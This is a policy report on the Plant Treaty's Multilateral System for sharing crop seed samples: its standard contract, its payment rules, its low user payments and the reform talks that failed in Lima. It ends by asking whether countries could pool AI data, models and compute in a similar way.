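# The Plant Treaty's Multilateral System as a Model for Sharing AI Access and Returns

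## What does the Plant Treaty pool, and on what terms can it be used?

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty) is an agreement between countries to share the seeds, cuttings and other living material that breeders use to develop new crop varieties. The members of the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) adopted it in November 2001, and it entered into force in June 2004. By April 2025 it had 154 members (153 countries and the European Union), according to *The International Plant Treaty* by the Crop Trust, which raises money for genebanks, the institutions that store and catalogue crop samples. The Multilateral System is the central part of the treaty. It is a common pool of samples that breeders and researchers can use under one fixed contract. Some of those who then sell new varieties must pay a small share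 of their sales into a fund for farmers, mainly in developing countries.

Such rules are generally called access and benefit-sharing. Users obtain genetic resources on agreed terms and give something back. Proposals to share AI across nations also combine wide access to a resource with a return from those who profit by it, so the treaty is an obvious place to look for a model.

### Why countries pooled their crops

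Most countries depend on crops that came from somewhere else. *Origins of food crops connect countries worldwide* (Khoury, Achicanoy and colleagues, 2016) traced the crops in the diets of 177 countries to the regions where people domesticated and diversified them. It counted a crop as foreign to a country if the country lay outside all of those regions. On average, foreign crops made up 68.7% of national food supplies and 69.3% of what countries grew. Malawi gets much of its food from maize and beans, which come from Central America and Mexico. Even Mexico, where maize was domesticated, gets between 44% and 52% of its calories from foreign crops.

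Those figures are about history, and a country that eats only foreign crops could still breed them from seed it already has. The pedigrees of modern varieties are better evidence that breeders keep needing each other's material. Halewood and Nnadozie (2008) point out in *Giving priority to the commons* that Sonalika, a wheat that farmers in developing countries planted on more than 6 million hectares in 1990, has ancestors from 15 countries and is far from unique. FAO's *The plants that feed the world* (2023) combined data on shipments of samples with data on production, trade and diets, and also found high interdependence for almost all of the most used crops.

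If a breeder had to strike a separate deal with each of those 15 countries, the bargaining would be worse than the number suggests. Breeders screen many samples, and only a few end up in the finished variety, so the parties would have to negotiate before anyone knew which samples, if any, were valuable. Ebert, Engels and colleagues (2023) report in *Critical Review of the Increasing Complexity of Access and Benefit-Sharing Policies* that in India, national and state authorities must consult the relevant local committee, one of about 270,000, before a foreign user can begin to negotiate. Small firms and public breeders often prefer to avoid the process.

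FAO's members had first tried to avoid this by treating crop diversity as the common heritage of humankind. Their International Undertaking of 1983, a voluntary agreement, left plant material free for anyone to collect, store and use. This arrangement did not last, because the varieties bred from that material were often not free. Since 1961 an international convention known as UPOV had given breeders exclusive rights over the varieties they developed, and after a 1980 ruling by the United States Supreme Court some countries also allowed patents on living inventions. Ebert and colleagues write that many people in the Global South concluded that northern seed companies were earning money from southern plants and returning nothing.

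The Convention on Biological Diversity, agreed in 1992, instead put genetic resources under the control of the state where they are found. A user needs that state's prior informed consent and must settle mutually agreed terms with it. This answered the complaint about fairness but introduced country-by-country bargaining, which suits crops badly. FAO's members began revising the Undertaking in 1994 and took seven years to finish.

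Their solution is in Article 10 of FAO's *International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture*, where the members first recognise that each state has sovereign rights over its own plant genetic resources, including the authority to decide who gets access. Then, "in the exercise of their sovereign rights", they agree to create a common system. The owners therefore chose to set up the pool, on terms they negotiated. Any party can give a year's notice to leave after two years of membership.

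### What is in the pool

The pool consists of samples that share a legal status but are held in hundreds of separate collections. For most material, whether a sample has that status depends on two tests.

One condition is that the crop appears in Annex I, a list at the back of the treaty that names 35 food crops and 29 forages (plants grown to feed animals). The list includes wheat, rice, maize, potato, cassava and banana, but not soya bean, tomato, groundnut, sugar cane or oil palm. Negotiators began in 1995 with a list of 231 genera and crops and agreed in principle to choose by importance for food security and by how much countries depended on one another. According to FAO's *Annex I*, the final list came out of a political exercise at the very end of the talks. It still covered crops that supplied about 80% of the calories people got from plants at the time. Most tropical forages and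 most vegetables were left out, so breeders of those plants have to use the country-by-country rules.

The other test is who holds the sample. The treaty automatically covers only material that is "under the management and control" of member governments and in the public domain. That includes a national genebank's wheat collection, but not a seed company's private breeding lines unless the company volunteers them. The treaty lets the Governing Body, the meeting of all members, reconsider access for private holders who kept their material out. Plants still growing in fields or in the wild remain subject to national law.

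Article 15 adds international collections to the pool. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, keeps some of the world's largest genebanks. These belong to no single country, and eleven of them have signed agreements with the Governing Body. By August 2025, members, international centres and others had listed about 2.6 million accessions, or distinct catalogued samples, as available in the pool. FAO's *Report to the Governing Body on the Implementation and Operations* (2025) gives this as almost 46% of all holdings reported worldwide. CGIAR's genebanks supplied 809,387 of the listed accessions, close to a third.

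In practice, the contract also covers some crops outside Annex I. The CGIAR centres use it for other crops that they held in trust before the treaty, and Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries' joint genebank have chosen to use it for unlisted crops, as Ebert and colleagues report.

### One sample, from request to variety

A breeder might request an old wheat variety from the genebank that the Leibniz Institute of Plant Genetics and Crop Plant Research (IPK) runs at Gatersleben, Germany. The seed comes with a contract between the breeder and the genebank, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement (SMTA), which they can sign on paper or accept with a click. FAO's *The Standard Material Transfer Agreement* explains that nobody may vary its terms. This saves time because the treaty's members already negotiated the terms, between 2004 and 2006, and breeders don't have to negotiate them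 again for each request.

Under the *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* that IPK sends out with its seed, the genebank must supply the sample quickly and either free or for no more than the minimal cost involved. It does not have to track what becomes of individual samples. It passes on the "passport data", the basic record of a sample's identity and origin, but does not guarantee that the seed is healthy or will germinate.

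The breeder accepts rather more:

- The breeder may use the seed only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture. Chemical, pharmaceutical and other industrial uses outside food and feed are off limits.
- The breeder may not claim intellectual property or other rights that would limit others' access to the material, or to its genetic parts or components, "in the form received".
- A breeder who keeps the sample in a collection must offer it to others under the same contract.
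- A breeder who hands it to someone else must do so under a new SMTA and notify the Governing Body. After that the breeder has no responsibility for what the next recipient does.

The second of these duties stops a company from claiming rights that restrict access to the old wheat itself, but not from owning what it breeds from that wheat. The contract clearly allows for this, since a later clause says that if a recipient obtains intellectual property over a product and assigns it to someone else, the payment duty passes to the new owner. It is harder to say when an isolated gene is no longer "in the form received", and the contract doesn't define the phrase.

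The breeder now crosses the old wheat with modern lines. While the work is unfinished, the breeder decides whether to share the results. If the breeder passes on a half-finished line, the SMTA goes with it, along with a note of the pooled ancestor, and the breeder may add further conditions, including a price. The treaty relies on this chain of contracts, whereas the bilateral system relies on tracking each sample around the world. If someone hands over a line without the paperwork, the next user may never learn that there is a duty to pay.

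The contract also needs an outside enforcer, because neither party to it receives the money at stake. A genebank in Saxony-Anhalt, for example, gains nothing by suing a seed company on behalf of farmers in Malawi. The drafters therefore included a third party beneficiary, which has legal rights under the contract without signing it. FAO fills this role on behalf of the Governing Body. It can demand information from either side, and samples if necessary, and it can start a dispute. The sides first negotiate and may then try mediation. If the dispute remains unsettled, it can go to binding arbitration under general principles of law, so that no one country's contract law governs. FAO's limited information weakens enforcement, because sellers report their own sales once a year and FAO can hardly open a dispute over a variety whose pedigree it doesn't know.

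### What the seller owes

If the company sells a new wheat bred from the pooled sample, it must pay only if three conditions are met. First, the product must be seed or other planting material, since grain sold for milling is exempt as a commodity. Second, it must incorporate the sample or any of its genetic parts, which a pedigree can show. The contract sets no minimum share, so a distant ancestor appears to count. Third, the variety must be closed, meaning that others cannot freely use it for further research and breeding.

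For a closed product, IPK's contract sets the payment at 1.1% of sales less 30%, or 0.77% of sales. This is a share of gross income, not of profits as the Crop Trust's summary says, so a company owes it even on a variety that loses money. If the product stays open, the contract encourages payment but doesn't require it. The treaty allowed its Governing Body to consider, within five years of the treaty's entry into force, making payment compulsory for open products too, according to the text on InforMEA, a United Nations treaty portal.

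Under the contract, a product is open if no legal or contractual obligation or technological restriction prevents others from using it for research and breeding. Varieties protected only by ordinary plant breeders' rights usually qualify, because the UPOV convention requires a breeders' exemption. A competitor may cross a protected variety with another plant and sell the result without owing the first breeder anything, so long as the new variety is sufficiently different. A patent usually lets the owner control breeding as well as sales, so competitors need a licence before they can breed with the plant, and the product counts as closed. However, patent laws differ between countries, and a firm with no patent could close a variety through a sales contract that forbids breeding.

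Payment is therefore compulsory only when a company stops others from breeding with its variety. If rivals may breed with it, the company owes nothing, no matter how much it earns from a variety full of pooled material. A decent argument for this is that an open variety gives something useful back to the pool. But Ebert and colleagues observe that most breeders may never seek a patent on a new variety, in which case the compulsory rule never applies to most of the pool's commercial users.

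The SMTA also lets a company choose instead to pay 0.5% of all its seed sales in the crop concerned, whether or not a given variety is closed or contains anything from the pool. The choice binds the company for ten years, and then for periods of five unless it gives notice. In exchange, the company owes nothing further under the 0.77% rule for that crop.

A firm might sell $40 million of wheat seed a year, including $10 million from one closed variety with a pooled ancestor. Under the ordinary rule, it would owe 0.77% of the $10 million, or $77,000. Under the crop-wide rule, it would owe 0.5% of the $40 million, or $200,000. The two payments would be equal if closed sales made up about 65% of the total (0.5/0.77), or roughly $26 million.

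| Sales of closed products with pooled material, out of $40 million | Owed under the 0.77% rule | Owed under the crop-wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 |
| $10 million | $77,000 | $200,000 |
| $26 million | $200,200 | $200,000 |
| $40 million | $308,000 | $200,000 |

A firm below the 65% line would pay more under the crop-wide option, but it would no longer need to work out which of its varieties descend from pooled samples. That may be worth something to a company with thousands of crosses. Another disadvantage is that the firm would have to pay sooner. The crop-wide payment applies to seed the firm already sells, whereas the ordinary payment isn't due until a new variety reaches the market. For forages bred from traditional varieties, that takes 21 to 24 years on average, according to a survey that FAO cites.

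### Who receives the benefits

Payments go into the Benefit-sharing Fund, which also takes voluntary contributions from governments and others. Little of the fund's money has come from users, and members could not agree on new rules. In Article 13, members agree that benefits should go primarily to farmers who conserve and sustainably use crop diversity, in all countries but especially in developing countries and those in transition from planned economies. Article 18 also gives these farmers priority, especially those in the least developed countries.

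The fund awards competitive grants to projects in developing countries rather than paying farmers a dividend. These projects support farming communities facing climate change and other threats to their food production. A panel of independent experts appraises the proposals and a standing committee of the treaty approves them, as *What Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture Are Available* describes. The grants are not tied to where a sample came from. If a company pays on a wheat with an Ethiopian ancestor, Ethiopian farmers have no special claim to the payment, but they can apply for a grant, like farmers in Peru or Nepal. The proceeds are pooled because the members had already given up on dividing a variety among its 15 countries of ancestry, and dividing the money that way would have raised the same problem.

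Money is only one of the benefits that the treaty covers, and the members describe access to the pool as a major benefit in itself. They also undertake to share three other things:

- **Information**, including catalogues of collections, descriptions of samples and the results of research on them. The SMTA puts part of this duty on users, who must make public any non-confidential findings about the material they received.
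- **Technology**, which developing countries are to get on "fair and most favourable terms", through research partnerships, joint ventures and access to improved varieties, though always consistently with intellectual property rights.
- **Training and facilities**, with priority for scientific education, for genebanks and laboratories in developing countries, and for doing the research itself there where possible.

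Ebert and colleagues think that improved crops and the technologies shared with them might be worth far more to countries than any payment the treaty could generate. They may well be right, but they offer no estimate, and the promises to share these benefits are much looser than the payment clause. Governments are to provide "and/or facilitate" access to technology, in line with their national capabilities, while the payment clause gives a seed company with a closed variety a rate, a due date and a bank account to pay into.

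## Has the system delivered exchange and money, and why did its reform fail?

By 1 August 2025, providers in 69 countries had reported sending out more than 7 million samples under the treaty's standard contract. FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025) counts 116,763 contracts with recipients in 189 countries, or about 17 a day since January 2007, averaging some 60 samples each. Recipients in countries outside the treaty signed 10,449 of them, roughly one in eleven, so a country can draw on the pool without joining the treaty. The pool has grown from 1.2 million listed accessions in 2013 to about 2.6 million.

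Kent Nnadozie, the treaty's Secretary, gives a slightly lower total of nearly 7 million samples in his summary of *A comprehensive analysis of the operations of the Multilateral System*, which the treaty's staff released in May 2026. The exchange is busy on either figure, but its results are harder to establish.

### Who sends the seeds and who gets them

By CGIAR's own count, its eleven centres sent nearly 6.1 million of the samples, more than half of them from CIMMYT, its maize and wheat centre. Most were improved lines from the centres' breeding programmes, not old varieties from cold storage. About 80% went to developing and transition countries.

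Most of this traffic runs from international centres to the South, and companies take little of what the genebanks send. This fits poorly with the old complaint that northern seed companies were profiting from southern plants. Of the samples that CGIAR's genebanks sent outside the network between 2019 and 2023, universities and advanced research institutes received 46% and national research organisations and genebanks 34%. Private companies received 9%, and farmers and non-governmental groups together received another 9%. The companies' share fell from 15% in 2020 to 4% in 2023. However, these percentages exclude the breeding programmes' lines, and a university can later pass what it breeds to a company.

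Counting transfers gives the same weight to a sample that sits in a freezer as to one that becomes the parent of a major variety. Nnadozie writes that improved varieties lie behind the figures, but he doesn't say how many. At the members' meeting in Lima in November 2025, African countries asked for data on how many recipients publish their results or share other non-monetary benefits, according to *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers United Nations environmental talks. The meeting invited CGIAR to report on social and economic effects "where feasible". The treaty's staff are still testing a method for measuring non-monetary benefits.

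It is also unclear how many of the 6.1 million samples would have been exchanged without the treaty. CGIAR's livestock centre has records of sending out forage samples since 1983, two decades before the treaty entered into force. The treaty may well have kept this exchange going once countries had asserted control over their genetic resources, given the cost of separate deals.

### What the Fund has received

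The record on money is much clearer. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025), a paper by the treaty's secretariat, gives the Fund's income from its start to 16 May 2025.

| Source | Amount received | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the pool, under the SMTA | $824,680 | 2.2% |
| Governments and the European Commission | $33,118,873 | 90% |
| Seed industry associations | $1,401,929 | 3.8% |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | $1,500,000 | 4.1% |
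| Other | $7,952 | 0.02% |
| **Total** | **$36,853,434** | **100%** |

Only six users had paid anything. Nunhems, a Dutch seed company, paid $732,301, or 89% of all user payments. Another Dutch company, Bejo Zaden, paid $88,135, and the other four paid $4,244 between them. User payments average about twelve cents a sample across 7 million samples.

Norway and Italy together gave $21.8 million, well over half of everything the Fund has received. Part of Norway's contribution comes from seed sales in the country, though FAO describes those amounts as very small. In practice the Fund has been a modest aid programme. Its three most recent grant rounds averaged $8.7 million each, and a round takes at least six years from call for proposals to final evaluation.

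Bilateral deals have brought in more money from users than the treaty's Fund has. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, sets rules for the country-by-country bargaining that the treaty was meant to avoid. In July 2026 the law firm Covington put the money from such deals at about $54 million. That is about 65 times the $824,680 the Fund has received from users, which is a closer comparison than the Fund's $36.85 million total because nearly all of that total came from donations.

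Even so, the two totals measure different things. The protocol covers much more than crops, including uses such as medicines that the SMTA forbids. A bilateral payment goes to whoever negotiated it, while a user of the pool pays into a common fund from which the provider may get nothing. Neither total accounts for the cost of bargaining or the research people dropped because bargaining was too much trouble. The comparison is good evidence that the treaty's payment rule has raised little money, but much weaker evidence that bilateral deals would have served crop breeding better.

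### Why users have paid so little

The contract's exemption for open varieties explains part of this, as does the long wait before a company has new seed to sell. The first contracts date from 2007, so a forage bred from a traditional variety would not usually reach the market before 2028. Many other crops take less time, but some of the pool's commercial results are surely still to come.

The recipients are another documented cause, since public institutes rarely sell seed on a scale that would produce large payments.

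The trade magazine Seed World Europe (2025), summarising an industry paper, puts commercial use of the pool in maize, soybean and cotton at "close to zero", because firms have other sources and don't find the pool's material competitive. The industry has an interest in keeping expectations of its payments low. Soybean and cotton are also missing from Annex I, so low use of the pool for those crops proves little about it, but the point about maize is more telling because maize is listed.

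Some firms may get pooled material without the contract. ProSpecieRara's *The Use of the SMTA by the USDA* (2025), by a Swiss group that conserves traditional varieties, criticises the United States Department of Agriculture for a practice that exempts seed companies from the SMTA's duties. The group wants members to state that domestic transfers require the contract, just as international ones do. The gap could be large, since North America accounts for 24% of the accessions listed in the pool, more than any other region. The amount of money lost this way is unknown.

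The same goes for outright evasion, since the treaty's staff have little to check sellers' own reports against. At Lima, Morocco proposed that the secretariat gather information from providers about their transfers and show it, in confidence, to the Governing Body. Canada objected and delegates deleted the clause. Patents offer only a partial check. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Patent landscape report* identified 399 patent documents on inventions based on crop genetic resources or their sequence data, but a patent on a trait doesn't establish that its owner got the trait from the pool. Low payments could therefore mean that almost nobody owes anything, or that many companies owe money and don't report it. The terms of the contract make the first explanation quite believable.

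### Twelve years of talks

Members recognised the problem early. The Fund received no payments under the SMTA in the two years before they met in Muscat in September 2013, according to *Plant Treaty Governing Body Identifies Need to Enhance Multilateral* (2014) by BENELEX, an academic project on benefit-sharing. At that meeting, they set up a working group and made higher user payments its priority.

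The agenda soon grew when Switzerland proposed opening the pool to all crops. Developed countries argued that a bigger pool would attract more paying users. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, governments then began treating payments and the crop list as "two sides of the same coin". Developing countries pressed for payments, while developed countries wanted a longer crop list. Genetic data later became a third subject of negotiation.

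Negotiators came close to agreeing on a reform in 2019, with a tentative compromise that would have added all crops in public collections to the system while letting each country exempt a limited number of native species if it gave reasons. But they could not agree on payment rates or genetic data, and the talks collapsed in Rome that November, largely over the data. Members did not even agree to keep meeting. They revived the working group in New Delhi in 2022 and a year later took the 2019 draft as their starting point.

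Four more rounds followed. At the last, in July 2025, co-chair Michael Ryan compared the process to a marathon and told delegates that "the stadium is now coming into view", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025). The three main disputes were still unresolved.

### Subscriptions and the crop list

Under a subscription, a company would pay a share of its seed sales every year for access to the pool, whether or not a particular variety contained pooled material. Developing countries wanted this to be the only way to get access. It would bring in money early and predictably, and nobody would have to trace pedigrees. The European Commission's *General Negotiation Principles* (2025) also called for a subscription-based system with "predictable and sustainable income", but wanted one that users would accept.

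Some developed countries wanted to keep single access alongside it, so that a user could take specific samples and pay only on products bred from them. They argued that this choice would make the pool more attractive. The argument is reasonable for a small breeder who wants two or three samples and would otherwise have to pay on everything it sells. The seed industry also asked for flexibility.

Given the choice, a company that expects to owe nothing on its products would choose single access over the subscription, which would then lose its income. The existing contract already has a similar option, which covers a whole crop for 0.5% of sales. Few companies can have chosen it, because even if all user payments over the Fund's life had come through that option, they would represent only $165 million of seed sales. The regions also disagreed on price, and some proposed rates differed by a factor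 of ten.

The industry sided with developed countries on the crop list. Bruins reports in *Strengthening the Multilateral System* that two trade bodies, the International Seed Federation and CropLife International, wanted the pool to cover a broad range of crops "along with the associated information". CGIAR uses the same contract for unlisted crops because running a separate system for them would be costly, even though they make up only 1% of the samples its centres distribute.

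Most developing countries were uncomfortable with adding everything, citing sovereignty over their plants. They had already opened their collections in return for payments that mostly never came, and one region would accept new crops only if each country could choose whether to add them. The working group tried gradual lists and generous exemptions, without success. *At a crossroads of sovereignty and science*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, objected that users would get new material without an equivalent rise in payments, which would favour industry over the farmers and countries that provide the material. Farmers' groups in India had warned that the talks could open the country's seeds to corporations.

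### Taking the trait without the seed

The dispute over digital sequence information is about whether a payment rule tied to physical material can still work when people change how they breed plants.

Suppose an old wheat in the pool resists a disease. A genebank reads its DNA and publishes the sequence. Researchers compare that sequence with those of several hundred other wheats, along with records of which plants fell ill, and find the gene variant responsible. A company can then use gene editing to put the same variant into its own elite wheat. The company gains the value of the trait without taking a sample or signing an SMTA, and its wheat has no pooled ancestor in its pedigree. The SMTA makes this easier by requiring the publication of non-confidential findings, which the members meant as a way of sharing benefits.

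AI models make the connection even harder to trace. A model trained on many sequences and trait measurements can learn which variants tend to go with resistance and suggest changes to a breeder's own line. The breeder may never look at the sequence of the old wheat, and the suggestion may draw on thousands of plants, so there might be no single sample to trace it to. The data for such models are growing. In 2023 the genebank of the International Rice Research Institute, a CGIAR centre, passed more than 114,000 accessions to the institute's breeders for a pilot study that used AI to measure traits across almost the entire collection. Those breeders remain bound by the SMTA's terms, but someone else who later trains a model on published results may not be.

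Seeds will still be valuable for some time, because someone has to grow the plants and measure the trait before the data are useful, and because a trait such as yield, which depends on many genes, is much harder to copy than resistance that comes from one. How much money the pool loses through data is conjecture, but data do offer a way around the contract, and cheaper sequencing and better models are making it easier to use.

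Developing countries wanted the SMTA itself to require payment for the use of sequence data. Some developed countries replied that the data fall outside the treaty, which covers plant material, and that digital sequence information has no agreed definition. They would accept only voluntary payments. African and Near Eastern countries went further at Lima and asked recipients of samples, including the CGIAR centres, not to publish sequences without the explicit consent of the country that provided the material. Such a rule would protect the countries' bargaining position but do serious harm to public researchers in poorer countries, who also rely on open data.

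### The last evening in Lima

The members met in Lima from 24 to 29 November 2025 and spent most of the week on the reform in closed sessions. On the last evening, the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, presented a compromise. Members would adopt the revised SMTA at once and leave its payment rates and thresholds to their next session, which would also settle the crop list. An advisory group would look into benefits from sequence data. In the meantime, members would note that subscription payments "could be considered" to cover the use of such data.

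Switzerland, Norway, the United States, Germany, South Korea and several others supported the plan. India, speaking for developing countries in Asia and for Latin America and the Near East, opposed it, as did Uganda for Africa. They complained that they had received a complex legal text late, in English only, after days of closed talks. They also objected that the plan would keep single access and that the contract would not require payment for sequence data.

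The United States said it would work on the reform between sessions only if members approved the contract and did not reopen its settled text. So although the chair's supporters could say that nothing would be final until the next session, developing countries would have conceded two of their main demands before they knew the price of access. They would have had only the rates and the crop list left to bargain with. Third World Network, a campaign group, similarly complained that the text would have expanded access and postponed the obligations on equity.

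Kopše offered softer wording under which members could "approve" the package "with a view to adopting" it later, or only "take note" of it. Delegates could not agree on what those phrases would commit them to, and because the Governing Body decides by consensus, a majority could not settle the question. Kopše recorded his proposal in the meeting's report and closed the discussion.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin doubts that another day or even another week would have produced a deal, and the parties' similar positions over twelve years support that judgment. The late text gave opponents a good reason to refuse, but the deeper obstacle was distrust, caused by the same lack of user payments that had made reform necessary. Developed countries asked providers to add crops first and expect the money afterwards, but providers could point out that only 2.2% of the Fund's income had come from users.

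### Since Lima

The old SMTA remains in force, and its income problem is unresolved. The trade magazine Seed World warns that countries could now move towards bilateral deals, with higher costs and less legal certainty for everyone. There is little sign yet of members leaving. Ukraine deposited its papers in June 2026 to become the 156th member, and the officers preparing the next session met in Rome in September. The treaty news that FAO (2026) published up to early November mentions no agreement on the reform.

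Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have meanwhile created a separate fund, the Cali Fund, for payments from users of sequence data. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) describes it as "nearly empty". The Plant Treaty's members noted at Lima that this mechanism does not alter their own rights and duties.

One question at the convention's meeting in Yerevan in October 2026 was who pays for genetic data, including data that AI systems use (González Senosiain 2026, *‘Where applicable’*). The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, left the most important part of that question for later and invited governments and others to submit views on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data should mean. A company that trains a model on public sequences looks like a direct user, but it is much less clear how to classify a breeder who pays for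 the model's suggestions and never handles a sequence. The draft asks for recommendations in time for the convention's next meeting, in Quito in 2028.

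## Could countries pool access to AI as they pool crop samples?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use the Plant Treaty itself as a model for sharing AI. The closest work is Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Ownership, Control, and Governance of the Benefits of Data* (2022), a study for FAO by de Beer, Oguamanam and Ubalijoro. It calls a framework modelled on the Multilateral System the "most viable – if not inevitable – path forward" for governing data worldwide, but concedes that negotiators designed the treaty's key provisions for physical material. *Designing the Microbial Research Commons* (2011), the record of a symposium on sharing microbes for research, includes an earlier talk about borrowing from the treaty.

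In writing on AI, the closest anyone comes to this comparison is a footnote in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It reads the Nagoya Protocol as a deal in which the Global South supplies genetic resources and gets a share of the benefits, and suggests that those resources "may be analogous" to the data commons, the mass of public material on which developers train their models. Poorer countries might also be able to offer safety in return, because AI misuse within their borders could harm rich countries too. Belfield leaves how much bargaining power this gives them to further research. The footnote is suggestive, but the Nagoya Protocol is about bilateral deals, not a common pool. Most of the comparison below is therefore inference from how seeds and AI differ, except where it names an author.

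### What could be shared

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has published the fullest account of the options. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use the term for efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. They distinguish three things that could be shared:

- the resources for building AI, which are computing power (compute), data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods
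- access to finished systems, through applications, through an interface that lets other software call a model, or through published model weights (the trained parameters)
- financial proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them

The Plant Treaty shares crop samples through a common pool and proceeds from their use through a fund. This section covers only the sharing of AI resources and access, because levies and funds for AI raise separate problems.

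Dennis and colleagues also distinguish between motives for sharing AI. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, meaning that a country can develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs. Governments with leading AI industries may want allies, customers or wider adherence to safety standards. These aims can conflict. Subsidised access to an American model could extend American influence and help a Kenyan business grow, while leaving Kenya more dependent on a foreign supplier.

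The same report sets out five challenges. Sharing may be redundant if markets spread the benefits anyway. It may be intractable because it asks companies and states to act against their interests. It may increase risks by helping people misuse AI or by adding competitors to a race in which developers skimp on safety. Leading states may refuse to share what they regard as strategic. They may also use sharing to coerce the countries that come to rely on it. The Plant Treaty's negotiators also faced intractability, but misuse and coercion are much more serious problems for AI than for crop samples.

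### A pool of data

In one possible arrangement, countries would contribute data and AI developers would draw on it under common terms. The pool might hold recordings of speech in languages that are rare online, medical records, or observations from farms. This arrangement looks most like the seed pool, because raw material would come from many places and companies elsewhere would turn it into products.

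The case for pooling is similar too. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) points out that one person's brain recordings cannot support an AI system, but recordings from tens of thousands of people can support valuable commercial ones. Dividing the credit among contributors would be at least as hard as dividing credit for a wheat variety among the 15 countries its ancestors came from.

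The grievance over AI is similar to the one over crop samples. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) observed that many models trained on public data had no process for returning value to the people who produced it. *Balancing innovation and equity* (Aneja and Shrivastava, 2026) calls for developers to disclose their training data, obtain consent and share benefits with creators in the Global South.

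However, contributors would probably have less bargaining power than countries have over seeds. Developers have already copied much of the public web, and a new contract won't undo that. A country can only withhold data that is not yet public, and developers may not need it. By early 2025 the largest known training sets held more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 128 million books, according to Dennis and colleagues, and developers were also training on data generated by their own models. Breeders can also bypass the pool. A speaker quoted in CGIAR's *Enhancing the Plant Treaty's Multilateral System* warned that once scientists know the genetic basis of a trait, they can look for it in unregulated sources elsewhere.

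Contributors would have the most leverage if their data were scarce and hard to imitate, such as health records from populations that existing datasets leave out. They would also have more leverage if they acted together, because one small country's refusal would have little effect on a large developer.

Countries would need to agree on terms before releasing anything. Chee (2021), in *Governance of Digital Sequence Information*, complains that companies developed Covid-19 vaccines from gene sequences in open databases and then made proprietary claims on the results. Open sequences also helped them develop the vaccines quickly, so closing the databases would have slowed that work. But Chee is right that a provider who has given data away without conditions has little left to bargain with. Cashdan describes models of "ethical AI" that would let researchers in the Global South build public-interest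 tools without opening all their training data to companies elsewhere. This would mean different terms for different users, whereas the SMTA offers everyone the same terms. Varying the terms would at least answer the objection that a bigger pool mainly helps whoever is best equipped to exploit it.

### A pool of models and compute

In the other arrangement, AI companies or their home states would contribute models or compute, and other countries would draw on them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), for example, proposes a joint AI developer created by treaty. All signatories would share the benefits, but the consortium might have to select its researchers carefully to prevent misuse.

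Almost every country needs foreign crops and has something to offer in return, but in AI the givers and takers hardly overlap. Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the most advanced developers were based primarily in the United States and China. Most members of an access pool would therefore contribute no models and little compute. The contributors would expect something else in return, such as compliance with safety standards, help with export controls or a market for their companies. Such an arrangement would be closer to conditional aid or an alliance than to a pool among countries that need one another.

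Bargaining power would lie mostly with the contributors. Once a country runs its public services on a foreign model, the supplier's government can threaten to cut off access. A few other countries, though not Malawi or Peru, have leverage because they control parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield lists the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and thinks such allies could use this leverage to secure a proper role in an American-led AI project.

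The seed pool also has an unusually helpful main supplier in CGIAR, which holds the material in its genebanks "in trust" for the international community. CGIAR has no seed business to protect, and giving samples away is part of its job. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have businesses to protect and no mandate to give access away.

A publicly funded developer could fill CGIAR's role for AI. The BigScience workshop is a small precedent. It trained openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputers, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). But Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if past trends continued, a single frontier training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. A public developer without that much money could still be useful, but its models would lag behind the best.

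Countries could also link the two arrangements, so that those contributing data received access to models in return. This is the closest AI equivalent of the seed pool and of the deal Belfield has in mind. It would give developers a reason to join if the data were good enough and unavailable elsewhere.

### How AI differs from seed

| | Seed sample | Compute | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
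| Can many people use it at once? | Yes, after a genebank multiplies it | No, each job takes capacity from others | Yes, within the limits of the provider's compute | Yes, but each user needs compute |
| Can the provider withdraw it? | No | Yes for cloud services, less easily for delivered chips | Yes | No |
| How serious is the misuse risk? | Usually low | Depends on what the user trains or runs | Can be high, but the provider can monitor and block users | Can be high, and the provider cannot block users |

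A genebank can grow more wheat when stocks run low, and one breeder's use leaves plenty for the next, but an hour on an AI chip can be used only once. A compute pool would therefore need a rule for rationing, which the Plant Treaty has never needed for its samples. Dennis and colleagues ask whether AI resources should be divided among countries per capita and whether the least developed should get more, or get them sooner, but they do not settle either question. The treaty's closest experience with rationing is its fund, which awards scarce money through competitive grants.

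Compute also stays useful for less time than crop samples do. An old wheat variety may supply a useful gene decades after a genebank stored it, but Belfield notes that new generations of AI chips make their predecessors outdated within years or even months. Contributors would have to keep restocking the pool, and could stop at any time.

Recipients of a published model, like recipients of seed, can copy it and pass it on whatever the provider later decides. This protects them from coercion, but it also means that nobody can recall a model that proves dangerous. If the provider hosts the model instead, it can withdraw a dangerous one, but it can also coerce users by threatening to cut off their access.

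Belfield describes a compromise in which a licensed company or public agency in each participating state would receive the model's weights, adapt them and run the service locally. Monitors would check that the licensed body did not copy the model or modify it in dangerous ways. For countries worried about dependence, this looks like the most promising version of an access pool, with the licensed body as a sort of national genebank. But every additional copy gives thieves another target, and Belfield reported in 2024 that even the AI companies did not meet the security standard needed to keep out cybercrime syndicates.

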